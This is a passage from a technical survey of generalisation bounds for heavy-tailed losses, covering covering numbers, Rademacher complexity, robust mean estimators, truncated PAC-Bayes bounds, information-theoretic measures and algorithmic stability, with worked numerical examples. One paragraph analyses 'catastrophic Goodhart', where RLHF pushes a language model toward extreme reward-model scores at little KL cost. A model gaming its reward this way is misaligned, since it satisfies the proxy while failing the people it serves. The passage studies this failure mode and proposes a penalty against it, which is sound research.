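One example is the class of predictions wx with a single weight w between 0 and 1, under the absolute loss |y − wx|, with inputs |x| ≤ 1 and a heavy-tailed target y. On any example, the losses of two weights w and w′ differ by at most |w − w′|, however large y is. The 50 weights 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 therefore cover the class at radius 0.01. Replacing a weight with its representative changes the risk and the empirical risk by at most 0.01 each, so the gap of every weight is at most 0.02 plus the union bound for N =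 50. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and u = 1, this bound is 0.157. A radius of 0.001 takes 500 weights and gives 0.150. With ten weights and inputs whose absolute values sum to at most 1, a grid at radius 0.01 has 50¹⁰ points, but the bound is only 0.26 because ln N grows in proportion to the number of weights.

This worked because the heavy tail was in y. If x is heavy-tailed, then for any two different weights there are examples on which the losses differ by an arbitrarily large amount, so no finite cover exists in this distance. Clipping the losses at B doesn't fix this, because when y = wx and x is large enough, the clipped loss is 0 for weight w and B for any other given weight.

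What clipping does help with is a cover in an average distance, such as the root mean square difference over the examples in a sample. Without a cap, a sample with one enormous x pulls all the weights apart, and the number of representatives at a given radius has no limit that holds for every sample. With a cap, no distance exceeds B. Mulumudi and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the covering number of the clipped class is at most

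d·ln( C₀·B/r )

for every distribution of examples, where d measures the size of the class and C₀ is a constant. With C₀ = 1, r = 0.01 and the level 464 from n = 10,000, this is 10.7·d. At n = 1,000,000 the level is 10,000, and the bound rises only to 13.8·d. A rising level therefore costs little.

Clipping is also safer than truncation here because it never increases the difference between two losses. Truncation sets losses above B to zero, which can increase the difference. With B = 464, for example, losses of 463.9 and 464.1 become 463.9 and 0. A good cover of the original losses may then be a poor cover of the truncated ones.

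If we only need to bound the gap between w and its representative, we can avoid clipping even when x is heavy-tailed. Moving from w to a representative within distance r changes the risk by at most r·E|x| and the empirical risk by at most r times the sample average of |x|, which the learner can compute. With r = 0.001, E|x| ≤ 1 and a sample average of 1.2, the two changes total at most 0.0022.

### A uniform gap bound without a cover

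Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class by how well its losses can correlate with random signs. Each example gets an independent random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each predictor's signed losses are averaged over the sample. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over samples and signs, of the largest average in the class. For example, consider the class of all predictors that have loss 0 on some finite set of memorised examples and loss 1 everywhere else. Some predictor in this class has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the complexity is ½.

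Eshima and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

risk ≤ empirical risk + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + u^(1/(1+ε))·( (1+ε)L/(εn) )^(ε/(1+ε)).

The last term is the bound for a single fixed predictor, with L rather than ln(N/δ). The average is the ordinary one. For the memorising class, the middle term is 1, as it must be, because that class always contains a predictor with empirical risk 0 and risk 1.

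The part of the bound that depends on δ is no larger for an infinite class than for one predictor. Let G be the largest gap in the class. Suppose all the observations but one are fixed, and let g be the predictor that would have the largest gap if the remaining observation had a loss of 0 for every predictor. The actual observation reduces g's gap by g's loss on it divided by n, so it reduces G by at most that much. Since g does not depend on the remaining observation, this reduction has a moment of order 1+ε of at most u/n^(1+ε), the same bound as for one fixed predictor. Eshima and colleagues extend the earlier Chernoff argument from sums to functions like G that have this property. It follows that G rarely exceeds its expected value by much, and the expected value is at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

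A bounded moment does not by itself make the complexity small, or even finite, so the complexity has to be worked out for each class. For |y − wx| with w between 0 and 1, a standard contraction inequality removes the absolute value, because |a| never changes faster than a. The target y then drops out, since it is the same for every w, and the complexity is at most half the expected absolute value of the average of ±x. If |x| ≤ 1, that is at most 0.005 at n = 10,000, and the gap is at most 0.12. If we know only that E|x|^1.5 ≤ 1, the moment inequality derived for the plain average limits the complexity to 0.029 and the gap to 0.17. So even with heavy tails in both x and y, the gap bound for this infinite class is not much larger than the 0.11 for a single predictor.

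### Excess risk over an infinite class

The excess risk still contains the upper deviation of h*, so plain empirical risk minimisation has the same problem for a class of any size. In the last example, that term alone is 2.0, even with the constant √2. Clipping solves this problem as before, and it does not increase the Rademacher complexity bound because the clipped loss, like the original, never changes faster than its argument. With a clipping level of 50, the complexity term is 0.06, the confidence term for the gap is 0.12, and the clipping bias and the upper deviation of h* add up to 0.15, so the excess risk is at most 0.33.

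Published bounds differ mainly in how δ and the complexity of the class combine. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, minimise Catoni's estimate of the risk and assume that every predictor's loss has a variance of at most v. With the estimator's scale tuned to δ, their excess risk is at most

12·√(2vL/n) + K·ln(2/δ)·( Γ₂/√n + Γ₁/n )

with probability at least 1 − 3δ, once n is large enough. K is a universal constant whose value they do not give. Γ₂ and Γ₁ measure complexity by generic chaining, which combines covers at many radii. Γ₂ uses the root mean square difference between losses, while Γ₁ uses the largest difference over all possible examples. Γ₁ is finite for the linear class when |x| ≤ 1 but infinite when x is unbounded.

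A second theorem of theirs replaces both with a high quantile of the complexity measured on the sample, so Γ₁ no longer has to be finite. For the linear class, however, the complexity on the sample is proportional to the root mean square of the inputs, so if x is heavy-tailed, this quantile can grow as a power of 1/δ.

Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, removes the dependence on Γ₁ in a cleaner way. His estimators lie between Catoni's and the median of means: they average within blocks and combine the block averages with a smooth robust function. For finite variance σ², the largest error over the class is at most a constant times

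E[ largest deviation of a plain average in the class ] + σ·√(L/n).

The plain average appears again, but only through an expected value, to which its rare failures contribute little. δ no longer multiplies the complexity. The gap bound of Eshima and colleagues also separates δ from the complexity, but this bound holds in both directions and needs a finite variance.

Fang and colleagues extend the method of Brownlees and colleagues to ε below 1 and obtain the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)). Their complexity term again has a factor of ln(2/δ), and part of it again depends on the largest difference over all examples. That part shrinks faster with n, but it must be finite.

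*Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Statistical Learning under Infinite Variance Assumption* (2022) minimises an average of losses passed through a slowly growing logarithmic function. Its guarantee holds only when the number of parameters is small compared with n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. For n = 10,000, this ratio is 1,086. The guarantee therefore does not cover models with more parameters than examples.

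Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst share α of losses. For this risk measure, Mulumudi and colleagues truncate losses at (un)^(1/(1+ε)) and bound the excess risk by the confidence term described earlier plus 4/α times the Rademacher complexity. The confidence term grows like L when δ is small.

They also state bounds that depend on ln(1/δ) for the version without truncation, but these can't be right as stated. When α = ½ and the loss is 10,000 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, the conditional value-at-risk is twice the average. Its true value is 0.02, but in about 1% of samples of 10,000 its empirical value is 2.00. Under their bound for a fixed predictor, the difference would exceed 0.34 in at most 0.5% of samples. The same example contradicts their excess-risk bounds for the untruncated minimiser when n is large.

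In the two-predictor example above, a single observation can flip the learner's decision even with the ordinary average. This weakness is therefore not special to conditional value-at-risk, although they present it that way.

The median of means also extends to infinite classes. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, need only a moment of order 1+ε, and their cover may fail on up to 0.32% of the blocks. This tolerance lets them handle heavy-tailed inputs, since a very large x affects only its own block. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) treats the same problem with trimmed means and, like Minsker, measures complexity by the expected largest deviation of the plain averages.

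The table lists the results with an explicit dependence on δ.

| Work | Order of the moment | Estimate of the risk | How δ enters | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aminian, finite classes | 1+ε, ε ≤ 1 | plain average | ln N + L, to the power ε/(1+ε) | risk above estimate |
| Eshima and colleagues | 1+ε, ε ≤ 1 | plain average | L^(ε/(1+ε)), added to the complexity | risk above estimate |
| Brownlees and colleagues | 2 | Catoni | ln(2/δ) times the complexity | excess risk |
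| Minsker | 2 | between Catoni and median of means | √L, added to the complexity | both |
| Fang and colleagues | 1+ε, ε < 1 | Catoni-type | ln(2/δ) times the complexity, before tuning | excess risk |
| Mulumudi and colleagues | 1+ε, ε < 1 | truncated, for the worst losses | √L and L, added to the complexity | excess risk |
| Høgsgaard and Paudice | 1+ε, ε ≤ 1 | median of means | L, added to the log of the cover size | both |

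Multiplying the complexity by 1/δ makes a practical difference, for example in k-means clustering, where the loss is the squared distance from a point to the nearest of k centres. For points with d coordinates, an earlier bound for the plain average requires a sample size proportional to (1/δ)·(dk·ln k + L). At δ = 0.01, the factor 1/δ makes the complexity term 100 times as large. Høgsgaard and Paudice compare this bound with their own for the median of means, which has no such factor and adds L to a complexity term slightly larger than dk·ln k.

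The median-of-means bound still requires too many observations to be usable as it stands. For u = v = 1, ε = 0.5 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks of 6.6 × 10¹¹ observations each, or 4.6 × 10¹⁵ in total. For 1,000 predictors at δ = 0.01, the union bound with truncated means requires about 240,000 observations for the same one-sided error. Høgsgaard and Paudice did not try to optimise their constants, and they note that proofs of this type often have large ones.

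## Bounds for randomised and data-dependent predictors

The uniform bounds of the previous section grow with the size of the whole class, even if the learner only chooses from a small part of it. A PAC-Bayes bound grows instead with the distance between a distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data and the distribution the learner chooses afterwards. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. A related family of bounds controls only the average gap over all samples and measures the influence of the data in other ways.

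### Prior, posterior and relative entropy

The prior π is a probability distribution over predictors that the learner fixes before seeing the sample. The posterior ρ is any distribution over the same predictors that the learner chooses afterwards, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The learner predicts by drawing a predictor at random from ρ, and the bound limits the average risk over such draws. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, also considers averaging the predictors' outputs, weighted by ρ. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as the absolute and squared losses are, the averaged predictor's risk is at most the average risk, so the same bound covers it.

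The price of moving from π to ρ is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = E_ρ[ ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) ],

where h is a predictor drawn from ρ. For a continuous class, densities take the place of probabilities. KL is zero when ρ equals π and positive otherwise.

Under a uniform prior over 1,000 predictors, a posterior that puts all its mass on one predictor has KL = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, the same amount that the union bound adds to L. A posterior spread evenly over 100 of them has KL = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. So if a learner cannot distinguish between the 100 best predictors, spreading the posterior evenly over them gives a smaller KL term than picking one.

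For a single real-valued weight with a standard Gaussian prior, a Gaussian posterior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.4 from the prior. Making the posterior ten times narrower adds 2.3, and a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite KL. With 100 weights, if the posterior keeps the prior's spread but moves each mean by one standard deviation, KL is 50.

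### The change-of-measure inequality

For any function g of the predictor,

E_ρ[g] ≤ KL + ln E_π[e^g].

The proof first changes the weights from π to ρ. This multiplies them by ρ/π, and the term −ln(ρ/π) in the exponent cancels that factor, so E_π[e^g] is at least E_ρ[e^(g − ln(ρ/π))]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the second expectation is at least E_ρ[g − ln(ρ/π)] = E_ρ[g] − KL.

The inequality is useful because ρ appears on the right-hand side only in the KL term. If we can bound the average of e^g under the prior, which doesn't depend on the data, we can bound the average of g under every posterior at once.

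### A truncated PAC-Bayes bound

As before, we assume that the loss X is nonnegative and that E[X^(1+ε)] ≤ u for every predictor, and we let Y be X truncated at a level B. The truncation bias is then at most u/B^ε, and E[Y²] is at most u·B^(1−ε).

Choose a number λ > 0. Since e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 for y ≥ 0,

E[e^(−λY)] ≤ exp( −λE[Y] + λ²u·B^(1−ε)/2 ).

Now let

g(h) = nλ·( E[Y] − average of the Y's ) − nλ²u·B^(1−ε)/2.

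Multiplying the n factors shows that e^g(h) has expected value at most 1 over the draw of the sample, for each predictor h. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the prior average E_π[e^g] also has expected value at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The change-of-measure inequality then gives E_ρ[g] ≤ KL + L. Dividing by nλ and adding the truncation bias, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every posterior at once,

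risk ≤ truncated average + u/B^ε + λu·B^(1−ε)/2 + (KL + L)/(nλ),

where the risk and the truncated average are averages over ρ. The best λ turns the last two terms into √(2u·B^(1−ε)·(KL + L)/n). This is the earlier fluctuation term with KL + L in place of L. The best-balanced level changes in the same way, to

B = (un/(KL + L))^(1/(1+ε)),

and the total width is 2.41·u^(1/(1+ε))·((KL + L)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

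For KL = 50, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5, u = 1 and δ = 0.01, KL + L is 54.6, the truncation level is 32 and the width is 0.425. For a predictor fixed in advance, the level would be 168 and the width 0.186. KL + L is nearly twelve times L, but the width grows only with the cube root of that ratio.

A Gaussian prior over weights usually includes predictors with arbitrarily large losses, so no single moment bound u holds for every predictor. The proof still works if g uses each predictor's own moment bound. These bounds then enter the final inequality only through their average over the posterior.

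The guarantee is for the average over the posterior ρ, and a single predictor drawn from ρ can do worse. A bound for the drawn predictor h has ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) in place of the KL term. Its failure probability is over the draw of h as well as the sample.

### A grid of levels

The ideal B depends on KL, and KL depends on the posterior, which the learner chooses after seeing the data. But the proof needs B and λ to be fixed in advance. At the ideal level the best λ is √2/B, so we can tie λ to B in this way and treat them as one choice. The width for a fixed B is then

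1.71·u/B^ε + 0.71·B·(KL + L)/n.

If the learner fixes B = 168, as for a single predictor, and KL turns out to be 50, the width is 0.78 instead of 0.425.

We can solve this by choosing several levels in advance, applying a union bound over them, and using whichever gives the smallest bound once KL is known. In the example, repeated halving from 168 gives the levels 168, 84, 42, 21, 10.5 and 5.2. The next level, 2.6, is useless because the first term alone exceeds 1, and u = 1 already limits every risk to 1. Six levels therefore suffice, and L rises by ln 6, from 4.6 to 6.4.

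| KL | Ideal level | Width at the ideal level | Width at level 168 | Width with six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 103 | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.425 | 0.779 | 0.431 |
| 500 | 7.3 | 0.892 | 6.1 | 0.903 |

The grid loosens the bound by 11% when the posterior equals the prior and by about 1% when the KL divergence is 50 or more, because ln 6 is then small relative to the divergence.

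For non-negative losses, the direct proof from the previous section also extends to posteriors and needs no truncation. It gives a width of

u^(1/(1+ε))·( (1+ε)(KL + L)/(εn) )^(ε/(1+ε))

around the plain average, or 0.254 in the example, before a similar grid for its own free parameter. The truncated bound on the risk is smaller than this one only in samples where the losses above 32 add up to more than about 1,700. Aminian proves PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds under the same moment assumption, alongside the uniform one, and they have this rate in n. He applies them to noisy iterative learning algorithms and to the Gibbs posterior.

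### The Gibbs posterior

Which posterior makes the truncated bound smallest? For a fixed B and λ, only the truncated average and KL/(nλ) depend on ρ. The distribution that minimises their sum is the Gibbs posterior,

ρ(h) proportional to π(h)·e^(−nλ·(truncated average of h)).

At truncation level 84, nλ is 169, so a predictor whose truncated average is 0.01 higher than another's gets 0.19 times the other's posterior weight. At level 42, the factor is 0.03. Lower levels therefore concentrate the posterior more on predictors with small truncated averages.

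Suppose 1,000 predictors have a uniform prior. The best has a truncated average of 0.20, another 99 have 0.21 and the remaining 900 have 0.50. At level 84, the Gibbs posterior puts 5% of its weight on the best predictor and nearly all the rest on the 99 with 0.21. Compared with choosing only the best predictor, this lowers the KL divergence from 6.9 to 2.3 and raises the truncated average from 0.20 to 0.209. With the six-level grid, the bound on the risk falls from 0.465 to 0.448.

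Because the six bounds hold together, the learner can compute a Gibbs posterior for each level and keep the one with the smallest bound.

### From Alquier's thesis to finite moments

Alquier introduced truncation to PAC-Bayes bounds in his 2006 doctoral thesis. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) describes and refines the method. Alquier splits each loss at a level B (n/λ in the 2024 paper), controls the part below B with a bound for bounded losses, and adds the expected value of the part above B.

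For losses with a finite moment of order p, Alquier used a smoother function, which subtracts K·x^p/B^(p−1) from each loss x and sets negative results to zero. With p = 1+ε, K is the same factor as for clipping. At ε = 0.5, K is 0.38, and the function peaks at B when x = 3B and returns to zero at x = 6.75B, so it lies between clipping and truncation.

Alquier set B to √n. His later tutorial suggested that the tail term would make the bound converge more slowly, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a better level avoids this. With B = (un)^(1/p), the familiar level that does not depend on δ, they obtain the rate n^(−(p−1)/p), which is n^(−1/2) at p = 2 and n^(−3/4) at p = 4, and approaches 1/n as p grows. KL enters the bound linearly at this level. To reduce its exponent to (p−1)/p, they also use a union bound, with one level for each unit interval of KL and failure probabilities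 proportional to 1/k² for the interval from k − 1 to k. This infinite grid replaces KL by 1.1·KL and adds a constant of about 5.6 to the logarithmic term. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) presents the same technique for every p above 1.

These fast rates hold only when the empirical risk is close to zero, because the bound multiplies the truncated empirical risk by a factor above 1. In one convenient setting the factor is 1.58, and multiplying an empirical risk of 0.3 by it adds 0.17 to the bound however large n is. The user can let the factor approach 1 as n grows, but the width then shrinks only like n^(−(p−1)/(2p−1)), which is n^(−1/3) at p = 2. With KL = 50, p = 1.5, u = 1, n = 10,000 and a truncated empirical risk of 0.3, the best setting gives a bound of about 1.1 on the risk. The six-level grid gives 0.73, because its proof uses the second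 moment of the truncated losses as well as their range.

The paper also incorrectly equates the expected value of the losses above B with the integral of P(X > t) from B to infinity. That integral is the expected excess over B, which is what clipping removes, but truncation removes the whole loss when it exceeds B. For example, if the loss is always 2 and B = 1, truncation removes 2 and the integral is 1. The required inequality still holds when p is at most 2, because the paper's tail constant 1/(p−1) is then at least 1. For larger p the constant should be 1, which affects the widths but not the rates.

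### Powers of 1/δ and other risk estimates

Other PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy tails have 1/δ outside any logarithm. They come from Hölder's inequality instead of the exponential change of measure. If D is a predictor's risk minus its empirical risk,

E_ρ|D| ≤ ( E_π|D|^(1+ε) )^(1/(1+ε)) · ( E_π[ (ρ/π)^((1+ε)/ε) ] )^(ε/(1+ε)).

Markov's inequality bounds the first factor, as it did for the plain average, and gives the same power of 1/δ. When ε = 1, the result is √(σ²(χ² + 1)/(nδ)), a bound that Alquier and Guedj published in 2018. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far ρ is from π.

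χ² can be enormous when KL is moderate. For the 100 Gaussian weights with KL = 50, it is e^100 − 1.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a bound for losses with finite variance that depends on the KL divergence and ln(1/δ), and compare it with three older bounds. With n = 10,000, σ² = 1, χ² = 200, an empirical risk of 0.025 and δ = 0.025, their bound is 0.17 and the best of the older bounds is 0.26. At δ = 0.000001, their bound is 0.21 and the best older one is 38.

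Hölder's inequality has the advantage of covering both directions. For a uniform prior over 1,000 predictors and a posterior on one of them, it gives a width of 126 at v = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. A union bound over two-sided intervals with the constant √2 also gives 126. In the earlier examples, a single spike lifts one predictor's empirical risk far above its risk, so the plain average cannot have a logarithmic bound in that direction.

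Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, obtains a bound with logarithmic dependence on the confidence level by replacing the empirical risk with a robust estimator that is easy to compute. He derives a new Gibbs posterior from this estimator. The bound holds with high probability and covers the excess risk, which depends on deviations of the estimate in both directions. It assumes that the first three moments of the loss are bounded, so it does not apply when the variance is infinite.

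### Bounds on the expected gap

We can bound the gap averaged over all samples and the learner's randomness, instead of bounding the gap for most samples. This guarantee is weaker, because an expected gap of 0.1 allows a gap of 1 in one sample out of ten.

For this purpose, we can use the average of the learner's posteriors over all possible samples as the prior, even though nobody could compute it. The expected KL divergence of the posterior from this prior is the mutual information I between the sample and the chosen predictor. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues note that for any other prior, the expected KL equals I plus the relative entropy between the average posterior and that prior, so no prior gives an expected KL below I.

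With expectations throughout, the direct proof gives, for non-negative losses,

expected gap ≤ u^(1/(1+ε))·( (1+ε)·I/(εn) )^(ε/(1+ε)).

At I = 50, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and u = 1, this is 0.25. No grid is needed, because I is a fixed number that does not depend on the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give versions of their truncated bounds in expectation, which replace I/n with the average information that the predictor carries about a single example. This average is never larger than I/n.

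For the Gibbs posterior there is an exact formula, which appears in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022). Let ρ be proportional to π·e^(−t·empirical risk) for some t > 0. Then

expected gap = (I + I′)/t,

where I′ is the relative entropy with its two arguments swapped: from the product of the separate distributions of sample and predictor to their joint distribution. To see why, write I + I′ as the expected value of ln ρ(h) when h comes from the sample's own posterior, minus its expected value when h and the sample are independent. The prior and the normalising constant cancel, and what remains is t times the expected risk minus t times the expected empirical risk. Nothing in this calculation requires light tails, as long as the quantities are finite.

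Since I′ is never negative, I is at most t times the expected gap. Putting this into the mutual-information bound and solving for the gap removes the information altogether:

expected gap ≤ u·( (1+ε)t/(εn) )^ε.

With u = 1, ε = 0.5, t = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.17. For a fixed t, the bound shrinks like n^(−ε), faster than the usual n^(−ε/(1+ε)), but the posterior never concentrates on the best predictors.

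Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues obtain the corresponding 1/n rate for losses between 0 and M by showing that the Gibbs posterior changes little when one example changes. Their constant contains e^(2tM). For M = 1, t = 5 and n = 10,000, their bound is 7.8, while the formula above gives 0.001 at ε = 1.

### Replacing mutual information

The main heavy-tailed bound of Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues, from October 2026, needs neither truncation nor non-negative losses. It measures dependence by

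V_α = E_h[ ( E_S| p(h|S)/p(h) − 1 |^α )^(1/α) ],

where p(h|S) is the probability of choosing h from the sample S, and p(h) is its average over samples. If h and S were independent, the expected gap would be zero, so the gap depends only on the difference between p(h|S) and p(h). Hölder's inequality separates this difference from the losses, and the von Bahr–Esseen inequality bounds the losses' contribution. For a central moment of order q = 1+ε and α = q/(q − 1), the result is

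|expected gap| ≤ 2^(1/q)·v^(1/q)·n^(−(1−1/q))·V_α.

The bound holds only in expectation. At ε = 0.5, α is 3. For a learner that uses the sample to choose among 1,000 predictors and picks each equally often, V₃ is 99.9, while the mutual information is at most 6.9. With v = 1 and n = 10,000, the V₃ bound is 7.4, and the mutual-information bound is 0.13 if u = 1.

The difference arises mostly because the bounds control deviations in different directions. Suppose the predictors' losses are independent, each equal to 46,400 with probability one in ten million and 0 otherwise, and the learner picks the predictor with the *highest* empirical risk. In 63% of samples, at least one predictor has a loss of 46,400, which makes its empirical risk at least 4.6. The selected predictor's expected empirical risk therefore exceeds its expected risk by about 2.9, so no two-sided bound could be close to 0.13.

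Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, give a similar example with a lighter tail. A rule selects one of m independent values, the largest with probability 1/ln m and otherwise one at random. If the values have the tail e^(−√x), whose mean is 2, the selected value averages 17 for m = 1,000,000 and 31 for m = 10¹². The mutual information rises only from 0.74 to 0.84, and its limit as m grows is no more than 1. They conclude that mutual information can be too weak to control generalisation under heavy tails. For non-negative losses, this conclusion holds only for the case where the empirical risk exceeds the risk, because the bound above controls how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk.

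This weakness matters where large values are desirable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.75 and mean 2.33. Moving 0.1% of the probability to rewards above a million raises the mean to about 2,300, with a KL divergence of only 0.016. Kwa and colleagues named this failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 10.4.

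### When the tails are lighter

The generalisation bounds of Zhang and colleagues, first posted in April 2026, assume sub-Weibull losses, whose tails fall at least as fast as 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ). Such losses have finite moments of every order, even when θ is below 1, so the assumption excludes the Pareto loss. With this stronger assumption, the bounds shrink like 1/√n and hold in both directions.

One version of the bound holds in expectation, and another holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. The second depends on (ln(3/δ))^(1/θ) and on the posterior average of L^(1/θ), where L is the logarithm of the probability ratio that defines KL. At θ = 0.5, both logarithms are squared. If KL = 50, then L averages 50 and L² averages at least 2,500, so dividing by √n at n = 10,000 gives at least 25 before any constants. For a non-negative loss with tail e^(−√x), the direct PAC-Bayes bound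 with ε = 1 and u = 24 gives 0.51 at KL = 50, but it only limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk.

| Bound | Assumption on the loss | Measure of dependence | Guarantee | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated PAC-Bayes with a grid | moment of order 1+ε, non-negative | KL | high probability | risk above estimate |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | moment of order p > 1, non-negative | KL or mutual information | high probability, or in expectation | risk above estimate |
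| Holland | first three moments | KL | high probability | excess risk |
| Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues | central moment of order between 1 and 2 | V_α | in expectation | both |
| Zhang and colleagues | sub-Weibull | logarithm of the probability ratio, to the power 1/θ | high probability, or in expectation | both |

A deterministic learner can make all these dependence measures infinite. One example is a learner that estimates a mean by the sample average, clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. Its output is a continuous function of the data, so each sample gives a single point that has probability zero under any smooth prior.

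Zhang and colleagues handle this case by chaining. They divide the interval into cells, repeatedly halve the cells, and measure only how much information the sample gives about which cell contains the output. Under mild conditions, this information grows at most linearly with the number of halvings. The distance between neighbouring scales halves at each step, so the sum over scales is finite when θ is 1 or more. For smaller θ the information enters with a higher power, but the distances still shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. The resulting bound holds in expectation.

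## Guarantees for a particular training algorithm

A more direct way to bound a deterministic learner's generalisation gap is to replace one training example and measure how much the predictor changes. An algorithm is uniformly stable with coefficient β if replacing any one of its n training examples changes the predictor's loss on any example by at most β.

For example, suppose a learner predicts every target with the average of the n training targets, and the loss is the absolute error. Replacing one training target y with y′ moves the prediction by |y − y′|/n, and no loss changes by more than that. So β is 1/n if all targets lie between 0 and 1, but no finite β exists if the targets are heavy-tailed.

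### Why the usual argument needs bounded changes

The expected gap between the risk and the empirical risk is at most β. If we replace training example i with a fresh one and retrain, example i is new to the retrained predictor, so its expected loss under that predictor is the expected risk. Its expected loss under the original predictor, averaged over i, is the expected empirical risk. These two expected losses differ only by the effect of replacing one example.

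This argument uses only the expected size of the change, so it also works for heavy tails. If the targets follow the Pareto distribution with tail index 1.75, two independent targets differ by 1.87 on average. The expected gap of the averaging learner is then at most 0.00019 at n = 10,000.

A high-probability bound needs more. The usual tool is McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent examples. If replacing one example changes a function by at most c, the function exceeds its expected value by more than c·√(nL/2) with probability at most δ. For a loss between 0 and M, a replacement changes the risk by at most β and the empirical risk by at most β + M/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

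gap ≤ β + (2βn + M)·√( L/(2n) ).

For M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.046 when β = 1/n but 3.1 when β = 1/√n. *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (2019) improves the order to β·ln n·L + M·√(L/n), which can still shrink as n grows when β is as large as 1/√n.

To prove his inequality, McDiarmid reveals the examples one at a time and applies Chernoff's method to the resulting changes in the function's expected value. Chernoff's method requires a finite moment generating function, so it works when the changes are bounded but fails when they have a Pareto tail, as it did for the plain average.

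### Stability with finite moments

At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, replaced the fixed limit on each change with a random one. Suppose that replacing training example z with z′ changes any loss by at most H(z, z′)/n, and that changing the test example changes the loss by at most G(z, z′). For the averaging learner, both H and G are |y − y′|. If H and G have finite moments of some order p ≥ 2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the absolute gap is at most a constant times

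E[H]/n + (‖H‖₂ + ‖G‖₂)·√(L/n) + (‖H‖ₚ + ‖G‖ₚ)·n^(−(1−1/p))·δ^(−1/p),

where ‖H‖ₚ is the moment of order p to the power 1/p. This has the same form as the Fuk–Nagaev inequality for the plain average, with a light-tailed term and a jump term. Mollenhauer and Fiedler also extend their version of that inequality from averages to functions of independent examples.

With n = 10,000 and all the norms equal to 1, the light-tailed term is 0.043 at δ = 0.01 and 0.074 at δ = 0.000001. Over the same range of δ, the jump term rises from 0.2 to 20 at p = 2, but only from 0.006 to 0.06 at p = 4. However, the constants are large. In the underlying concentration inequality, the light-tailed term has a factor of 7.7 at p = 2 and 31 at p = 4. The bound also requires more stability than the one for bounded losses, because it vanishes only if the effect of one example shrinks faster than 1/√n.

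*Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments* (2026), a set of slides by the same authors, simulates ridge regression and plots the probability of a gap above y divided by that of a gap above 1.5y. The ratio levels off as y increases, as it would for a power-law tail, whereas it would keep growing for a Gaussian tail. The simulated errors have only 1.1 finite moments, fewer than the theorem requires, so the plot illustrates the power law but does not test the theorem.

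For orders between 1 and 2, Lei and colleagues prove a concentration inequality but no bound on the gap. One follows from the tools used for the plain average. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most (2H + G)/n. As the examples are revealed in turn, each change in the gap's expected value has mean zero given the earlier ones, which is all that the tangent-line inequality behind the constant 2^(1−ε) needs. So if E[(2H + G)^(1+ε)] ≤ k, the gap lies within

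( 2^(1−ε)·k/(δn^ε) )^(1/(1+ε))

of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the width for the plain average with k in place of v.

The power of 1/δ is unavoidable in a two-sided bound. Suppose the averaging learner's targets are 20,000 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and otherwise 0. In about 0.35% of samples, one large target raises the prediction to 2, the risk to about 2 and the empirical risk to about 4. The learner has to limit the influence of a single example for the bound to depend on the logarithm of 1/δ instead.

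### Clipping a vector

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeatedly drawing an example, computing the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's weights, and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than B to length B and keeps its direction. With B = 10, the gradient (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (6, 8).

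The scalar bounds also hold for vectors, with length in place of absolute value. If a random vector X has E‖X‖^(1+ε) ≤ u, clipping it to length at most B shifts its mean by at most K·u/B^ε, where K is the earlier clipping factor (0.38 at ε = 0.5). The expected squared length after clipping is at most u·B^(1−ε).

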